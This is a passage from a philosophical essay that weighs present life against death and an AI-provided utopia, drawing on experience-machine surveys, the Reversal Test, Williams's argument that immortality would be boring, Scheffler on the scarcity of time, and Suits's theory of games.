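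For decades many philosophers treated Nozick's argument as decisive. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, names 28 scholars who have stated or implied that it is. But the argument depends on most people ranking real life above the machine, and on their doing so because it is real. Researchers can test both claims with surveys.

### Would you leave the machine?

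Weijers put Nozick's 1974 offer to first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused ignored some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing, and some cited responsibilities to others. These concerns are sensible, but they aren't evidence that reality is good in itself.

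Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, reversed Nozick's question by asking people whether they would leave the machine. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that someone has plugged your brain into an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. De Brigard gave each version of the story to about 24 students who had never studied philosophy. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine. When the real life was in a maximum security prison, 87% stayed, and when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

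The prison put the students off, so they cared about more than reality. They presumably cared about more than pleasure too, since otherwise most of them would have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether it is real or virtual.

The groups were too small to estimate the percentages precisely. The difference between 46% and 50% is one student, and with 24 people a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, makes the more basic objection that De Brigard's reversed story doesn't remove any bias towards the familiar. The machine is now the familiar option, so the bias favours it.

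Basil Smith doubted that the preference for staying was a bias. In another of De Brigard's versions, life outside was nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% chose to stay. Smith asked a more varied group in two countries and stressed that leaving would mean starting their lives again, and 71% chose to stay. Weijers (2019), *There's No Place Like Home*, describes Smith's explanation as a "rational preference to hold on to things of value", such as people and places. This fits the story well, because everyone a student has ever loved is in the program. She may stay simply because she doesn't want to lose them, even if they turn out to be software.

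### A stranger called Boris

To keep familiarity from favoring either option, Weijers asked about a stranger, Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Of 77 students, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than had accepted the original offer.

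Weijers attributes 16 of the 40 points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to the half-and-half history, so the effect of the history alone is fairly small. In an earlier run of the experiment, 60% of 124 students sent Boris to the machine when he had that history and 48% of 93 did so when he didn't, a difference that Weijers reports as just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

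A near-even split weakens the claim that almost everyone rejects the machine, but it doesn't show that reality is worthless. Rowland noticed that Boris had a far better time in the machine, so someone could value reality and still think that the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between them for Boris. Reality was the choice of 73 (90%). Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

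The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's study is severely undermined because it didn't let people answer "the two lives are equally good", which is what a hedonist should say. This objection seems too harsh. Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If many people had been indifferent, they should also have split more evenly between the boxes.

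A better objection is the "freebie problem" (Weijers and Nicholls 2018, *Freebie Problem*). When two lives are equally pleasant, someone who chooses the real one gives up no pleasure, so even a person who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose it in case hedonism is false. The 90% result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, or at least don't rule out that it matters, but not how much weight they give it.

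The experiments' results are consistent with one another if people weigh three things. Let e be the extra enjoyment in the machine, r the value a person puts on reality, and f the value she puts on keeping the life she is used to. Someone already in the machine stays if e + f is greater than r. For Boris, who is used to both lives, f drops out and the machine is preferable if e is greater than r. Rowland set e to zero, so even a tiny r was enough to favour reality. In the original offer f counts against the machine, and in De Brigard's prison story both e and f count in its favour.

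If real life in Monaco is at least as enjoyable as life in the machine, then e is zero or less, and people who value reality will stay only if f outweighs the value they place on reality. Half the students chose to stay. Some may have expected to be lonely in Monaco, but the rest must have put a good deal of weight on the life they already had. De Brigard and Smith disagree about whether giving it that weight is a mistake.

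### A pill, and friends who have already gone

In a study by Hindriks and Douven, 29% of respondents would plug into an experience machine, whereas 53% would take a pill that gave them the pleasant experiences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia warns against treating the two as the same choice, because the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone on the pill still talks to her real sister, though she may feel cheerful at a funeral. The pill is much closer to U than the machine is in that it leaves people in the real world. The higher figure for the pill suggests that some people who refuse the machine object to leaving the real world but have no great objection to artificial happiness.

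The later experiments in Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) tested how much other people matter. In one survey, he offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine that would give them a far more enjoyable life, free of illness, among simulated and "enhanced" versions of their favourite people, and 42% said that they should accept. In a version given to another 101 people, all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Acceptance rose to 68%.

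Weijers concludes that reality is much less attractive without the people one loves. That is plausible, but the second story also gives you some reason to think that the machine is a good choice, because everyone you trust has chosen it. Even then, 32% stayed out, although everyone they knew had gone in.

People who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept the first offer. Each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, cut the odds of staying out by about 37%. More surprisingly, people with supportive relationships were also more likely to accept, perhaps because they thought the machine would continue those relationships. Weijers, who called this part of the study "fishing", tested many variables without correcting for their number, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

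In Löhr's study, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, philosophers' answers to different versions of the scenario were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others misread or resisted some part of the scenario. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals to enter the machine to status quo bias, and adds risk aversion as an explanation. He also points to users of virtual environments such as Second Life who find meaning there.

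### Would a native of utopia move here?

Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. It is hard to notice in oneself, because almost any way of life has good features that can be given as reasons for keeping it. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* and applied it to technologies for increasing intelligence. Someone who opposes raising a quantity is asked whether lowering it would be better. If she opposes that too, she should explain why the present amount is the right one. Very few amounts can be better than all those near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of them.

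*Reversal test*, a page on LessWrong, gives lifespan as an example. Frienby, who wants everyone to keep dying within about a century, would have to explain why a century is better than sixty years and better than two hundred. "Because it is natural" would not be enough, since the natural lifespan could have been a different length. An explanation might still exist, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet this kind of challenge, for example by pointing to the risks of a change or the burdens of the transition.

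Applied to U, the test is effective against some objections but not others. It works against objections to reducing disease, because hardly anyone wants more disease and it would be strange if we had just the right amount now. It doesn't work against someone who wants a twenty-hour work week, because she rejects both her present forty hours and U's complete absence of forced labour, and so isn't defending the status quo. Nor does it work against someone who wants AI to run nothing, because she would also change the present, though in the opposite direction from U. Clarke (2016) argues on general grounds that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought.

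We can also reverse the choice and offer a woman born in U a move to our world. She would have to accept a real chance of cancer, a job she couldn't afford to lose and death at about eighty, and she would leave behind everyone she knows. She would almost certainly refuse. (Some natives of fictional paradises do want to leave, but fiction is weak evidence of what real people would choose.) Many people who now say P > U would probably have said U > P if they had been born in U.

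But her refusal doesn't show that U is better, because she is as used to her world as we are to ours. Rowland's objection to De Brigard applies here too. A fairer question would be modelled on the story of Boris. Suppose a stranger has spent alternate years in U and in today's world, has good friends in both, and must now settle in one. Someone who would choose today's world for him has a reason for P > U that doesn't depend on what she is used to. Someone who would choose U for him but P for herself should either suspect a bias or be able to name something she would lose by leaving today's world that he would not.

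### Cohen's case for keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues that it can be right to prefer what we have because we have it. He defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for how much value it has, or she may value it because of its special relation to her. Cohen considers more briefly the idea that we must accept some things as given.

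A father would not exchange his daughter for a kinder and cleverer girl, and nobody thinks he is making a mistake. Cohen claims that something similar holds for valuable things in general. A nurse could feel the same way about her hospital, or a villager about a dialect with only a few thousand speakers. They can admit that U would contain better things and still not want it to replace the hospital or the dialect. Nebel concludes in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational.

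Cohen's argument is the strongest reply to the Reversal Test, because it explains why both sides might refuse to move. By his reasoning, the native of U should keep her own friends, songs and institutions, and we should keep ours. Bostrom and Ord would ask each side to show that its own world is better than the alternative, but neither side needs to claim that. For the same reason, Cohen's argument can't show that P is the better world. It gives people who already live here a reason not to replace what they have, but someone choosing a world to be born into would have no such reason.

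In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how much weight the reason to keep what we have should carry against other considerations. Suppose what we have is worth 100 and being ours adds 20. Then we should refuse a replacement worth 110 and accept one worth 150. A good enough utopia will outweigh the bonus unless the bonus is unlimited, and an unlimited bonus would mean that nobody should ever replace a draughty old school with a better one.

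Cohen's argument also applies only to things that have value. Being part of our world does not give anyone a reason to cherish malaria, so the argument does not support keeping all of present life as it is. It supports keeping the valuable things that U would destroy, and which things those are depends on how U arrives. A utopia that people can join or ignore might destroy very little.

Cohen's view can even affect where death ranks, because D leaves the rest of the world as it is. If U replaces everything a woman cares about, and she is more attached to those things than to her own survival, she might choose to die so that they remain, which gives P > D > U. Parents and soldiers have made similar choices for particular people and places. But she has this ranking only when U is for everybody. If she is choosing only where she herself will live, the things she loves survive either way, and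 she can visit U without harming them.

Philosophers sympathetic to Cohen disagree about why existing things should have this protection. Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) distinguishes three versions of the view and finds problems with two of them. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) drops the general bias and argues that certain features of a thing can directly justify conserving it. On that account, a person who wants to keep something has to say what is worth conserving about it. This also seems the best practical way to tell an attachment from a bias. If someone says "I would miss my choir," one can check whether U would still have the choir. "I just don't want everything to change" is too general to check in this way, though it may be an honest first attempt at identifying a particular loss.

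### From the tank to a real utopia

Much of the case against the experience machine doesn't apply to U. People in U know where they are, and their friends are real. They can study real stars and walk in real forests, so they keep whatever contact with a deeper reality we have now. U allows people to spend their days in experience machines but doesn't require it. If someone refuses the machine only because it would delude them, that objection gives them no reason to rank P above U.

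The remark about suicide doesn't apply to U either, because it depends on there being no fact about what someone in a tank is like. There are such facts about people in U, who can be witty, faithful or cruel to each other. They may have fewer occasions for courage where nobody is ill or poor, but a shy man can still ask someone to dance. Most people don't seem to rank even the machine close to death. De Brigard's students overwhelmingly preferred it to prison, and most prisoners want to go on living. In Rowland's scenario, Boris would die if he made no choice, but participants couldn't select death as an answer.

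The result machine is much closer to U. An AI that does all the necessary work produces real results that people would otherwise have produced. Patients really do recover, for example, but without a nurse's help. Nozick asked whether it is misguided to keep looking for more that machines could do for us, since we may want "to live (an active verb) ourselves". This partly supports the commenter who needed to be useful, but people in U can still bring up children, fall in love and quarrel with their neighbours themselves. The objection grows stronger the more the AI also decides for them whom to meet, what to learn and how to settle their quarrels.

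The argument against hedonism also applies to U. If pleasure isn't all that matters, showing that people would be happier in U doesn't settle whether U is better than P. But the experiments suggest that many people will give up something they value for a large enough gain in happiness, especially when their present life is bad. The surveys about family and friends also suggest that many people's answers to an offer of U would depend on who else was going.

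## Williams's argument that an endless life would be worse than death

A world without disease might let people live for centuries, but the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* that dying eventually is better than living forever. He thought that anyone who lived long enough would either become unbearably bored or turn into a different person.

### A woman of 342

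Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek and the opera that Leoš Janáček based on it. Elina Makropulos's father, a court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. One dose prevents ageing for three hundred years, and as Williams tells it, she is now 342 and has been 42 all that time. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become bored, indifferent and cold. She refuses a second dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

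Williams seems to have got her age wrong. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) accepts a correction to 337 and suggests that he may have been fond of 42 because he was that age when he gave the lecture behind the essay. He also follows the opera's ending. According to *Zur Dramaturgie von Janáčeks Libretto zu der Oper Die Sache Makropulos*, a study of the libretto, Čapek's heroine leaves the stage with a sarcastic laugh, while Janáček moves the action towards her death.

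Elina's behaviour before the last scene makes her a poor example of someone who has long wanted to die. She spends much of the plot trying to recover the formula because, as OperaWire's *Opera Profile* explains, the first dose is wearing off and she needs another to gain 300 more years. She may have feared death without loving life, but however bored she was, she was still trying to stay alive. She has also had to hide behind a series of false names while everyone around her aged, and three centuries of that might make a person cold even if she had plenty left to do.

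### Reasons to go on living

Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A person has a conditional desire only on the assumption that she will go on living. In an example from *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017), she may want a dental procedure, but she doesn't want to stay alive in order to have it. A categorical desire doesn't rest on that assumption, so it can give her a reason to live. A woman who wants to finish her novel or see her son grow up has a reason to be alive next year. Most people with such desires never ask themselves whether to go on living.

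This also explains why death is usually bad. The woman with the unfinished novel has a reason now to avoid dying, whatever being dead is like. This is a reply to the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because it is absent while we exist, and we no longer exist once it comes. The more common reply, which Rebello (2019) broadly accepts in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, is that death is bad because it deprives a person of more good life.

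Williams's argument for preferring a life that ends can be set out in eight steps:

1. Categorical desires give the person who has them a reason to go on living.
2. Death is therefore bad for anyone who still has them.
3. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it will always be me, and only if the life will serve the aims I now have in wanting to survive.
4. I remain myself only while I keep roughly the same character, and only a limited range of experiences can mean anything to a person of a given character.
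5. In an endless life I will therefore either keep my character and use up that range, or change.
6. If I keep my character, I will lose my categorical desires and fall into a boredom like Elina's.
7. If I change, or live a series of lives with no memory of the earlier ones, the later life won't serve my present aims, and the person living it may not be me.
8. So an endless life isn't worth wanting, and it is better to die at some point.

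Step 6 needs another premise. A person without categorical desires has no reason to go on living, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to die, since she might be indifferent. For death to be better, the boredom has to be bad in itself, and Williams plainly thought it was. A conditional desire could fill the gap. Almost everyone wants not to be wretched if they are going to live, and if living means being wretched for ever, that desire is a reason to die.

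### Too early or too late

Williams's argument doesn't imply that people should die now. He wrote that death "tends to be either too early or too late", and for most people alive today it would be too early. Someone with a novel to finish should rank present life (P) above death (D), and Elina would have been right to do the same when she had lived only 42 years.

Williams concludes that present life is better than an endless life that nobody can leave. Whether dying now is also better than the endless life depends on how bad the boredom is. If every bored year is even slightly worse than nothing, an endless run of them will outweigh any number of good years at the start, so present life ranks first, dying now second and the endless life last. If the bored years are merely blank, the endless life contains several centuries of good life and nothing bad afterwards, so it ranks above dying now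 and probably above present life too. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) describes Williams's view in a way that fits the first case, with an indifference so bad that it would be better to die before it set in.

Elina could end her life by declining the elixir, and by the time she did, she had lived more than four times as long as most people do. If her first two centuries were good, she may have had a better life than any of ours. Williams's reasoning most favours a life that lasts as long as a person's categorical desires and then stops, which for almost everybody would be longer than P. A real test of the case against E has to rule out any way of ending that life. *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (New Statesman, 2019) does this by imagining an irreversible elixir that makes suicide impossible.

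### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 that not every pleasure becomes boring with repetition. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that you can, but others are repeatable, including good food, music, sex and prayer. Even these would become boring if someone pursued them mechanically, so Fischer requires, according to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), that a person spread them out suitably over time.

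Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. His example shows that repetition needn't be boring, but it doesn't answer Williams, because people want water if they are going to live, and hardly anyone stays alive in order to drink it. Fischer gives a better example of an endless, comfortable life with some good meals and music every week and great sex once a month. He admits that it lacks love, friendship and achievement. Still, it is hard to believe that a person living this way would have no reason to prefer it to death. That is enough to rank such a life above D, though it may well rank below P, which has the things it lacks.

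Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin then turn to desires directed at the world or at other people. They suspect Williams's side of picturing life's projects as the books in a large library, which a reader with enough time would finish. But people keep writing new books. Shelly Kagan, who shares Williams's pessimism, imagines a mathematician who after a million years meets an unsolved problem and thinks "so what?", because it isn't new in a way that can still engage her. More books wouldn't help her. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also answer that much of what people value isn't information and so can't run out in this way. For example, nobody who has had many friends says he has now got everything there is to get out of friendship.

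Their longest example is medicine. They list cancers, heart disease, malaria and a dozen other conditions, and doubt that researchers will ever cure them all before new ones appear. That may be a good answer to Williams in a world where ageing has stopped but people still fall ill, but it doesn't work in U, which has no disease and where AI would do the research if there were any. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) suggests the pursuit of knowledge as another inexhaustible desire, but in U it would survive only in people who don't mind that a machine may already know the answer. Friendship, love and art are safer examples. So life in U could last as long as the lives these philosophers defend but offer fewer of the projects meant to fill them.

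Burley (2009) reports that Fischer also finds Williams's standard too strict, because Williams asks for something that would make boredom *unthinkable* and nobody asks that of an ordinary life. Boredom may also pass. Someone who lost interest in everything for twenty years and then regained it would have had a bad spell in a long life, so Williams's argument requires the loss to be permanent.

People surely differ in how easily they would tire of life. The philosopher Thomas Nagel could not imagine ever becoming bored with it and wondered whether Williams was "more easily bored" than he was. Gorman defends a weaker version of the argument that allows for such differences. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This seems the most defensible form of Williams's view, since nobody has lived even 150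 years and any confidence about the ten-thousandth year must come from imagination. The same lack of experience weakens confidence that an endless life would be good. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims.

### Forgetting, and treating boredom

Greene tries to avoid relying on imagination. He notices that Williams assumed people who live for ever would remember everything, in "a world of Bourbons, learning nothing and forgetting nothing", a reference to the French royal family. But repetition bores people only if they remember it. A diner who has forgotten eating the same meal at the same table can still find it exciting. Greene therefore proposes a memory like ours, fairly accurate about recent years and fading further back, and suggests keeping very similar experiences at least a few hundred years apart.

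An endless life need not seem repetitive if a person's experiences vary enough that she forgets the details of each one before she repeats it. Suppose she remembers only the last 150 years in any detail, and there are 400 years' worth of different things worth doing. She can go through them again and again without her life ever seeming repetitive to her. This is so even if her character stays the same and, as Williams said, only a finite range of experiences suits it.

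Forgetting does threaten Williams's other condition, that the later life should serve her present aims. In year 900 she won't remember her children's names. Greene replies that the fading is gradual, so she always remembers the recent past, and a chain of overlapping memories leads back to the beginning. Such a chain is enough to make her the same person on many theories of personal identity, though not all. David Lewis, for example, held that a man as old as Methuselah, who lives to 969 in the Bible, might be a series of different persons who share some of their stages.

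Aims change within an ordinary life too. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, points out that people outgrow their commitments as they age, even when they remember having had them. A girl of ten cares about almost nothing that will occupy her at fifty, but she has good reason to want to reach fifty. If Williams's condition requires her later life to serve the aims she has now, it is too demanding. A looser condition, that each stage of life grow out of the one before, is easier to accept, and a life with fading memory can meet it. Still, much of what makes people want to survive concerns particular people and projects, and these give them less reason to want to reach their 900th year than to reach next year.

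Greene's more general reply is that boredom is a state of the brain. Doctors treat anxiety and depression with drugs, and nobody thinks that a patient who recovers has become a different person. Depression is an especially close comparison because it often involves a loss of categorical desire. If mental states depend on physical ones, technology that controlled the physical states could prevent boredom. To rule this out, Williams would have to show that the same person can't survive for a very long time without the brain states that produce boredom. Greene finds no successful argument for that in Williams's work or elsewhere.

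This defeats the claim that boredom is inevitable, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks that boredom can be the right response. If a man has told the same joke to the same friends every night for a thousand years, a drug that makes him find it funny again treats only the symptom. People who would take a pill for pleasant experiences will think that is fine. Others will still ask whether anything in so long a life is worth doing, however the man feels about it.

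### Scheffler on the shortage of time

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), thinks an endless life would undermine valuing itself. He gives three main reasons. First, a human life consists of stages, from birth through maturity to decline and death, each with its own tasks and rewards. Second, people value health, safety and security because they know about illness, danger and loss, which he thinks immortals could not understand. Third, people decide what matters to them knowing that their time is limited, and with unlimited time they would not need to choose one thing over another. He concludes that "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all".

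Williams expects E to be miserable, while Scheffler expects that its inhabitants could not value anything in the way we do. On Scheffler's view it is unclear whether E is worse than D, because E contains no recognisable life to compare with D. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence* he accepts that fearing death is reasonable, and he argues that our confidence in our values depends much more on other people surviving us than on our own survival. He would therefore rank the extinction of humanity far below his own death.

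One objection is that U, like any technology people could realistically hope for, would not make anyone immortal in Scheffler's sense. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish "medical" immortality, which is freedom from ageing and disease, from "true" immortality, which is being unable to die at all. A medically immortal woman could still fall off a cliff, so she would know what danger and loss are. If her chance of a fatal accident were 1 in 2,000 each year, she would live about 2,000 more years on average, with a 61% chance of living at least 1,000 more years and less than a 1% chance of living 10,000 more.

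The same distinction helps with the related worry that people with unlimited time would never get round to anything. The philosopher Todd May writes that "there would always be time", so that he could be a philosopher first and a novelist later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that a medically immortal person can't count on being alive later. They add that Elina's lifespan compares with ours roughly as ours does with that of people 150 years ago, and that longer lives haven't made us listless. This comparison is weak because much of the rise in life expectancy during the twentieth century, from 47 to about 76 by the figures they quote, came from fewer children dying. Adults who reached old age in 1900 had about as much time to plan with as we do.

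Other critics argue that even a truly immortal person would have a reason to choose. Greene points out that she might prefer good things sooner. Suppose she owns a bottle of wine that gets 5% better each year. If she doesn't mind waiting, she will never drink it, because next year will always be a better time to open it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called a problem of this kind the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. But if she values a pleasure 10% less for each year she has to wait, then waiting a year multiplies the wine's value to her by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and she should open it tonight. If she didn't care about anything more than a thousand years away, she would plan much like someone with a thousand years to live.

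Some philosophers, including Greene in other work, think it is irrational to care less about the distant future. Ferrero's objection doesn't depend on whether they are right. He argues that choosing and valuing require scarce opportunities, and that opportunities can be scarce even in an endless life. A father who lives forever will still have only one chance to see his daughter in her first school play. Ferrero also doubts that a life needs an end to have a satisfying shape, and compares an endless life to a piece of music that keeps reaching resolutions and going on.

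Niko Kolodny, commenting on Scheffler's book, gives the simplest counterexample to the claim that valuing requires death. Small children care intensely about their parents' attention and learning new skills, although they have little grasp of death. Scheffler could say that children merely want these things and don't yet value them, but he would then have to explain what adult valuing adds and why it requires death.

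Greene tests all of these views with an example in which you live exactly the life you will in fact live, but instead of dying you retire into a machine that gives you endless pleasure. Your life before the machine has the same value as it would if you died, unless the pleasure afterwards destroys that value in a way that death would not, which is very hard to believe. The example shows that an endless life can be at least as good as the ordinary life it begins with, though not that the years in the machine are worth having. Martha Nussbaum wrote in 1994 that removing mortality would bring about "the death of value as we know it", but she later took this back.

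### A thousand years in utopia

U doesn't promise an endless life, but limiting life to, say, a thousand years wouldn't avoid Williams's argument. According to an essay published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, Scheffler noticed that the argument applies as much to a very long life as to an endless one. Elina was bored after three centuries. In a finite life, though, the number of bad years is limited, so one can weigh them against the good ones.

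Suppose a woman has 60 years left under P, and a year in which she has something to live for is worth 1 to her in either world. In U her categorical desires last for 300 years, and each year of boredom after that subtracts *b*. If dying now is worth 0, P is worth 60 and a thousand years of U without an exit is worth 300 − 700*b*.

| Cost of a bored year (*b*) | Value of U | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
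| 0.1 | 230 | U > P > D |
| 0.4 | 20 | P > U > D |
| 0.5 | −50 | P > D > U |

The same premises about boredom can therefore produce three different rankings, and a moderate increase in how bad a bored year is can change the first ranking to the last. If she can leave when she likes, U is worth 300 whatever *b* is, and she should rank it first. An exit also answers Gorman, since she no longer has to bet on her temperament. She would need to use it carefully, because an interesting century might follow a bored one.

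The other half of Williams's dilemma is a weaker objection to U. If she gradually becomes someone whose life means nothing to her present self, the years after the change count for zero and U is still worth 300. The change counts against U only if she dreads the person she would become, as some people who fear U do.

Fischer and Greene give her no reason to rank P above U because of length, as long as her desires can be renewed or her memory fades. But they don't show that U is better. Greene leaves open whether longer lives are good all things considered, and Fischer's favourite projects partly depend on problems that have been solved in U.

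Scheffler's argument has less force against a thousand years than against eternity, because a thousand years is still limited. But he seems to require more than a limit. John Templeton Foundation's *The legacy paradox* attributes to him the view that valuing requires a *moderate* scarcity of time, neither too much nor too little. He would have to explain why eighty years is moderate and a thousand isn't, the kind of question that defenders of the present lifespan face under the Reversal Test. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, describes the alternative view that time is simply a medium in which value can exist. On that view, a longer good life is better than a shorter one.

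Scheffler's second reason applies to U however long its people live. If people can't value health without knowing illness, then abolishing disease would prevent even someone who died at eighty from valuing it. This seems wrong. Most people now living have never seen a case of smallpox, yet they can understand why it is good not to have it. They may take their health for granted, but that is less bad than smallpox was.

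Another argument for limiting lives concerns other people. Noonan (2013), in *The Life-Value of Death*, argues that a person's death can be good because of what it does for others and for the natural and social systems on which everyone depends. Abundance in U would somewhat weaken this argument, since the old would not be using up food the young need. But the old might still keep the best houses and the leading parts in the theatre, and if nobody died, there might have to be very few children. Someone could reasonably want to live a thousand years herself but vote for a world in which everyone, including her, lives two hundred.

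## Suits and Bostrom on a world where nothing needs doing

The commenter who wanted to be useful would have the same complaint about a utopia where everyone died at eighty, because nobody there would need their help either. Two philosophers have each written a book largely about this problem. Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a comic dialogue about games, and Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a week of fictional lectures on life after superintelligent machines have made human effort unnecessary. Both think such a life could be very good, though Suits ended his book with a vision of people who can't bear it.

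### The Grasshopper's reason for dying

In Aesop's fable the grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food, and in winter he starves. Suits keeps the plot but makes the Grasshopper the hero. If there were no winters to guard against, he says in a passage quoted by Griffioen (2017), in *Asshoppers and Grants*, his own life would be "vindicated and that of the ant absurd". He explains his death to his followers roughly as follows:

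1. If he stores no food in summer, he will die in winter.
2. If he does store food, he will no longer be the Grasshopper, who by definition doesn't work.
3. He must do one or the other.
4. He is "just the Grasshopper, no more and no less", so for him, ceasing to be the Grasshopper is the same as dying.
5. So he can't escape death.

This makes working and dying equally bad for the Grasshopper, but dying is preferable because if he doesn't work, he at least gets a few months of play in the summer first.

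Step 4 isn't true of most people, though it may be true of a character in a fable, who stands for a single way of life. A woman who takes a dull warehouse job for the winter is still somebody's sister and plays the trumpet at weekends. Suits has Skepticus, a follower of the Grasshopper, make a similar objection, that people are part grasshopper and part ant and want to be both.

The Grasshopper also has an argument about what work is for, which The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes. He says a prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only when she must do so to get something better, such as survival. She also tries to reduce the number of good things she must give up, ideally to zero. So the ideal outcome of prudence, like that of preventive medicine, is that it is no longer needed. If a farmer works only so that his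 family can eat and dance, he loses nothing he cares about when a machine brings in the harvest.

This is a good argument for U > P if work is a sacrifice. It is much weaker for a surgeon who loves operating, because her work doesn't keep her from anything she would rather do.

In utopia the Grasshopper would also lose his reason to die. *The Defence of the Ant*, a 1984 dialogue, continues the story into January, when two of his hungry followers consider taking refuge with an ant who has stored enough food for a dozen insects. In U, AI provides for everybody, as the ant could for those two.

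### What would be left to do

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. A golfer's goal, getting a ball into a hole, can be described without mentioning golf. She uses only the means the rules permit, which are clubs. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball. And she accepts the rules just because they make the game possible, an attitude Suits calls "lusory", from the Latin word for play.

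Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, discusses John Tasioulas's objection that a war fought within humanitarian law would count as a game, since the law forbids some efficient ways of winning. The fourth part of Suits's definition of a game seems to answer this, because an army that spares hospitals should do so to protect the patients, not to make the war more challenging.

A carpenter today uses a hammer because someone needs a house. If anyone could get a house by wishing for it, a person who still built one by hand might hold the hammer in exactly the same way, but he would be playing a game, because he would be overcoming an unnecessary obstacle.

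Suits's Utopia goes much further than U. Machines controlled by telepathy do all the work, and there is no government or art. People have solved their problems with each other and know everything there is to know, so nothing they do needs to be done. Suits concludes that playing games is the only occupation left and calls a life of games "the ideal of existence".

That seems too quick. Singing in the bath or lying in the sun with someone you love is not an attempt to overcome an obstacle, and both would still be worth doing in Utopia. Thomas Hurka, who admires Suits's definition, makes the more modest claim that playing games is one of several things good in themselves. In U there would be even more to do, because people could still quarrel, misunderstand their sons and be ignorant of a great deal. AI could not take over all of this. For example, it might help a man see that he owes his brother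 an apology, but he would have to apologize himself.

Suits also thought games would be essential because scientists who solve a major problem often feel let down and want another one. He called this the Alexandrian condition, after Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer. Games provide an endless supply of new challenges. In a 1984 paper, he wrote that people with plenty of everything would "die—or go mad—from boredom", and that those who couldn't learn to enjoy the new games would die out.

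Yorke makes sense of these gloomy remarks by dividing Suits's Utopia into two periods. At first, people miss their jobs and act them out as "occupational methadone", and some may kill themselves. Later, the survivors take up much better games designed to occupy them fully. Yorke doubts that games and suicide are the only options, because people might also learn to live well with boredom.

He compares the first period to retirement, which gives some people time for important projects and leaves others feeling that their lives are pointless. In Utopia, everybody would retire at once. Retirement is some of the best evidence we have about life without needed work, but retired people differ from the inhabitants of U in two ways. Many are ill or short of money, so U should be easier. But they can look back on forty years of being useful, which someone who grew up in U couldn't do.

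Yorke's main objection is that Suits expects the great games of the future to be unlike any we know, so we have no good reason to believe that a life spent playing them would be ideal. Suits sometimes said that he was only describing what must eventually happen. But he also said that this future would be great and that we should start designing the games now, as the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) points out. Children's make-believe gives us some idea of what such games might be like, since nobody wins and it can go on for as long as the players want. It is much less clear whether adults could enjoy anything like it for decades.

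### Utopians who outlaw their machines

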